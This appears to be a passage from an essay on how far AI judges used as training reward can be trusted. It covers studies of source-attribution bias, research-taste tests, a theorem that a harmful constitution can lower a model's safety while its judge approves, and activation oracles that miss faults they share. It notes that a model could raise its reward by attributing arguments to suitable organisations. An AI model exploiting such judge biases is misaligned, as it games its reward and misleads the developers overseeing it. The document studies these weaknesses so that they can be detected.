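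In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a research goal, the results so far and two possible next steps, a choice with no known correct answer. The paper that reported those results had recommended one step, and the other came from a similar paper. Where models rejected the recommended step, they agreed with one another enough to suggest that they shared some preferences. Those preferences need not be mistakes, because the recommendation could have been a poor one. But treating the models' agreement as confirmation would mean counting one preference several times.

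A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly the value of extra judges declines. If *n* judges are equally accurate and the errors in their scores have a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error as much as averaging this number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

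### When the named source changes the score

An AI judge can also score the same argument differently depending on who supposedly made it. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) begins with a small audit in which models rated short policy arguments from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4 scored an argument for Germany's constitutional debt limit at 0.65 when no source was named. The score fell to 0.58 when the argument was attributed to a foundation close to the Social Democrats, because the model judged such a foundation unlikely to make it. In another run, the score for an argument to relax the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to a politician known for fiscal caution. The model reasoned that someone who gives up a long-held position probably has good grounds.

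The audit could not separate the effect of the source from the effect of earlier ratings in the same conversation. Loi therefore ran a preregistered study, meaning that the plan was public before the data came in. Five chat models and a separate evaluator produced 2,976 usable ratings, with each rating in a fresh request. GPT-6 Sol gave these average scores to two arguments about American AI policy:

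| | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The gap between the two names was 0.28 on one argument and almost zero on the other. A simple preference for one organisation doesn't explain this, because it would have raised that organisation's score by about as much on both arguments. Nor does a difference in quality, which would have put the better argument ahead by about the same amount under both names. Loi thinks the model's expectations about what each organisation would say affected the argument's score, although the study did not isolate that cause. GPT-4o and the separate evaluator showed little of this effect on any pair tested.

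It is reasonable to consider who is making a claim and what they have to lose when nobody can check the claim directly, and Loi does not conclude that judges should ignore sources. But the models mixed up several questions, such as whether the attribution was believable and whether the argument was strong. They also had no stable policy. In one conversation Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that only the reasoning and evidence should count, and in another it wrote that considering the source was important.

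If a judge in training behaved like this, a model could earn a higher reward by attributing its argument to a suitable organisation. A constitution that asked for the "stronger argument" would prevent this only if the judge ignored the attribution when comparing arguments.

### Judging safety research

Some of the clearest evidence of poor judgment comes from AI safety research, a subject on which developers would very much like help. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart.

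Other researchers' preferences matched these labels an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models tested in August 2026, at 60%. The others scored between about 41% and the high fifties, which is hard to distinguish from guessing on so few pairs.

More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest reasoning effort, but did not consistently help the other models tested this way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability does not guarantee good judgment here.

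Part of the weakness comes from models concentrating on how well a proposal answered its prompt, a short description of a research problem. The instructions told both people and models not to concentrate on this. On pairs written for the same prompt, Baig and colleagues traced 42% of the models' predictions to this consideration, compared with 5% on pairs from different prompts. Removing the prompt raised the models' accuracy on same-prompt pairs by 17 percentage points.

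Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different prompts. If that figure comes from the same set-up as the overall 60%, the model was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. Eighteen pairs are too few to establish a rate, but if a judge is usually wrong on a recognisable kind of case, using its judgments as reward would do harm in those cases.

The test measures agreement with researchers, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research. The researchers also had the advantage of discussing the proposals with a colleague. Still, the result fits a finding in *Beyond Better Ideas (2026)*, which had people and models rank proposals on 20 research questions. The models' rankings agreed less with a human panel than single human reviewers' rankings did. A model could give scores close to the panel's average and still fail to pick out the proposals that people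 thought better. Picking out the better answer is usually what matters for training, since the reward depends on which answer scores higher.

### A constitution that makes the model worse

All these experiments assume that the judge is trying to apply a sensible standard. Young considers what happens when the standard is bad. Pretraining text includes pages that endorse manipulation, deception and violence, so a model probably learns to represent these attitudes as well as decent ones. Young's theorem is that if it does, there is a constitution that makes the model less safe when developers train it on the resulting verdicts.

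The proof assumes that a constitution can activate at least one direction in the judge, v_c, that points away from true value, v∗, so that v_c·v∗ is negative. Young calls this assumption mild. The condition for improvement then works in reverse, and average safety falls.

Suppose a harmful constitution activates the direction (−0.8, 0.6) in Young's two-dimensional example, where the first coordinate of a unit vector is its agreement with true value. One round of training adds this to the writing direction, (0.1, 0.995), and gives (−0.7, 1.595), or about (−0.40, 0.92) after rescaling to unit length. The model was nearly indifferent to safety before training and now favours unsafe answers. If the constitution activates the same direction again, the sum becomes (−1.5, 2.195), and agreement with true value falls to about −0.56 after rescaling.

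The same arithmetic compares the writing direction with the direction that the constitution activates, which shows how each judge would evaluate its own loop.

| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good constitution: agreement with true value | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Good constitution: agreement with the judge | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Harmful constitution: agreement with true value | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.56 |
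| Harmful constitution: agreement with the judge | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would think both runs had succeeded, the harmful one slightly more so. The counter-inductivist's rule likewise passed its own test. The harmful constitution is worse in one respect, because counter-induction supported itself only while its predictions kept failing, whereas this judge would keep approving the outputs no matter what happened in the outside world.

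Such a constitution could look harmless. Young suggests that well-meant phrases about "authenticity" or "not being preachy" might activate a harmful direction without anyone noticing, and recommends testing a constitution by its effect on the model's behaviour. Combining several constitutions might also limit the damage from a bad one. Deliberate sabotage would be harder because it requires access to the training process.

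The theorem shows that bad values could pass through the loop as easily as good ones. It comes without experiments and gives no specific reason to doubt any constitution in use. Doubting a particular constitution would require evidence about that document, such as a model that behaved worse after training on it.

### How far do these doubts reach?

People are biased judges too. In *Label Over Logic? (2026)*, participants rated the reasoning in 32 comments on news headlines, and source labels on the comments swayed people more than they swayed language models. Loi cites an older experiment in which Democrats and Republicans agreed more with harmless aphorisms when these were attributed to their own party. Experts also often disagree. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science (2026)* reports that reviewers' preferences matched only 61% of the time. In TASTE, agreement between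 researchers was 53% before the discussions and the selection of confident judgments.

It would therefore be unfair to reject AI judges for failing a standard that people also fail. Comparing them with people may even give a good reason to prefer an AI judge for some tasks. But the fact that people share a flaw doesn't remove doubts about the AI judge.

A more promising reply is that doubt about a model's judgment on one kind of question does not extend to other kinds. A model that cannot tell which research proposal is better may still recognise that an answer insults the user. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measure. The best methods substantially reduced these failures. The agents did not have to judge whether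 their ideas were good, because the benchmarks measured how well they worked.

This reply is sound but incomplete, because someone still has to find out where the judge is reliable. Neither the judge's approval nor its average accuracy is enough to tell, as the puzzles about trains that run past midnight showed.

Developers can find some faults by using only the judge. The simplest test is to show it the same two answers in both orders. A judge that picks the first answer both times is inconsistent. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, this happened with 55.4% of pairs, and with 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Random variation alone can't explain these rates. If a judge chooses A with probability *p* each time, regardless of order, its choice changes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. The order itself must therefore affect the verdict.

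Baig and colleagues found that swapping two proposals moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and that models whose probabilities moved more tended to be less accurate. Instability is therefore a useful warning even when nobody knows the right answers. Developers can run similar tests by changing the named source of an argument or the label that says who wrote an answer. Unlike Roxanne's daily comparison of the gauge with itself, these tests can show that the judge is unreliable.

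Tests that change an answer's position or name cannot find a fault that those changes don't affect. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer will prefer it in either position and under any name.

MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues that gives an unusually direct example of such a blind spot. The researchers started with small models that had an implanted fixation on either Italian food or military submarines. From these they built "activation oracles", models trained to report on what is going on inside another model. An oracle built from a model with the food fixation tended to miss that fixation in other models but still detected the submarine fixation, and the reverse was true of oracles built from the submarine models. A model can therefore be poor at detecting a fault it shares even when it detects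 other faults well.

### What makes a check independent?

A check is independent of a judge if their errors have different sources. The check's usefulness depends on its accuracy on the cases the judge gets wrong, which can be very different from its overall accuracy.

Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers, and developers add a second judge that also accepts 20% of them. If the judges' errors are unrelated, the second accepts a fifth of the wrong answers that got past the first, so only 4% of all wrong answers pass both. If the judges share most of their errors, the second might accept four-fifths of the wrong answers that got past the first, so 16% pass both and the second judge adds very little. Replacing it with a cruder check that accepts 40% of wrong answers, but whose errors are unrelated to the first judge's, would let only 8% through.

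Exact tests come closest to this ideal. A printed timetable, a puzzle solver or a proof checker does not share a language model's way of reasoning. Such tests have their own errors, usually because they leave something out. A program can pass every test and still fail on a case the tests do not cover, and a proof checker confirms only the statement someone typed in, which may not be the one they meant. If a model writes the tests, they are also less independent. A model that fails to change the date after midnight may make the same mistake in the answer key.

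Most of what a constitution asks for has no exact test, so developers need human audits. People are slow and inconsistent, and they have weaknesses that models exploit, such as a preference for long answers. But they can notice consequences in the world, and many of their mistakes have causes that a model does not share. Human verdicts can also improve a model judge. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* describes training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on scientists' preferences between research ideas. On new pairs, the trained model beat the strongest baselines by an average of 14 percentage points. An audit loses some of its value if the auditors read a model's verdict first, or if developers train on the audited cases and then reuse them as a test.

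A judge from another model family is cheaper than a person and can catch errors peculiar to one developer. If Anthropic's reward led a model to tell every troubled user that they are "valued", a judge from another company would not necessarily score the phrase highly. Such a judge would be less useful against a popular misconception, because companies pretrain on much of the same public text, and a mistake that is common on the web can enter every model regardless of architecture. Errors can also spread through synthetic data, since one developer's model may learn from text that another developer's model wrote. Awuni and colleagues cite work on "preference leakage", which can arise when the judge and the training data have overlapping origins.

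Their own panel shows how limited such a check can be. It used four model families from four companies, but its verdicts matched the two researchers' shared verdicts only 57.1% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched 42.1% of the time. Other panels may do better, particularly with newer models, and some of the mismatch may be due to the researchers.

A second judge's independence from the first therefore depends on the kind of error, and developers can estimate it. They can collect questions whose correct answers people or exact tests have established, pick out the wrong answers that the first judge accepted, and measure how many of these the second judge rejects. If the second judge rejects 80% of wrong answers in general but only 20% of the ones the first judge accepted, it is a much weaker check than its overall accuracy suggests.
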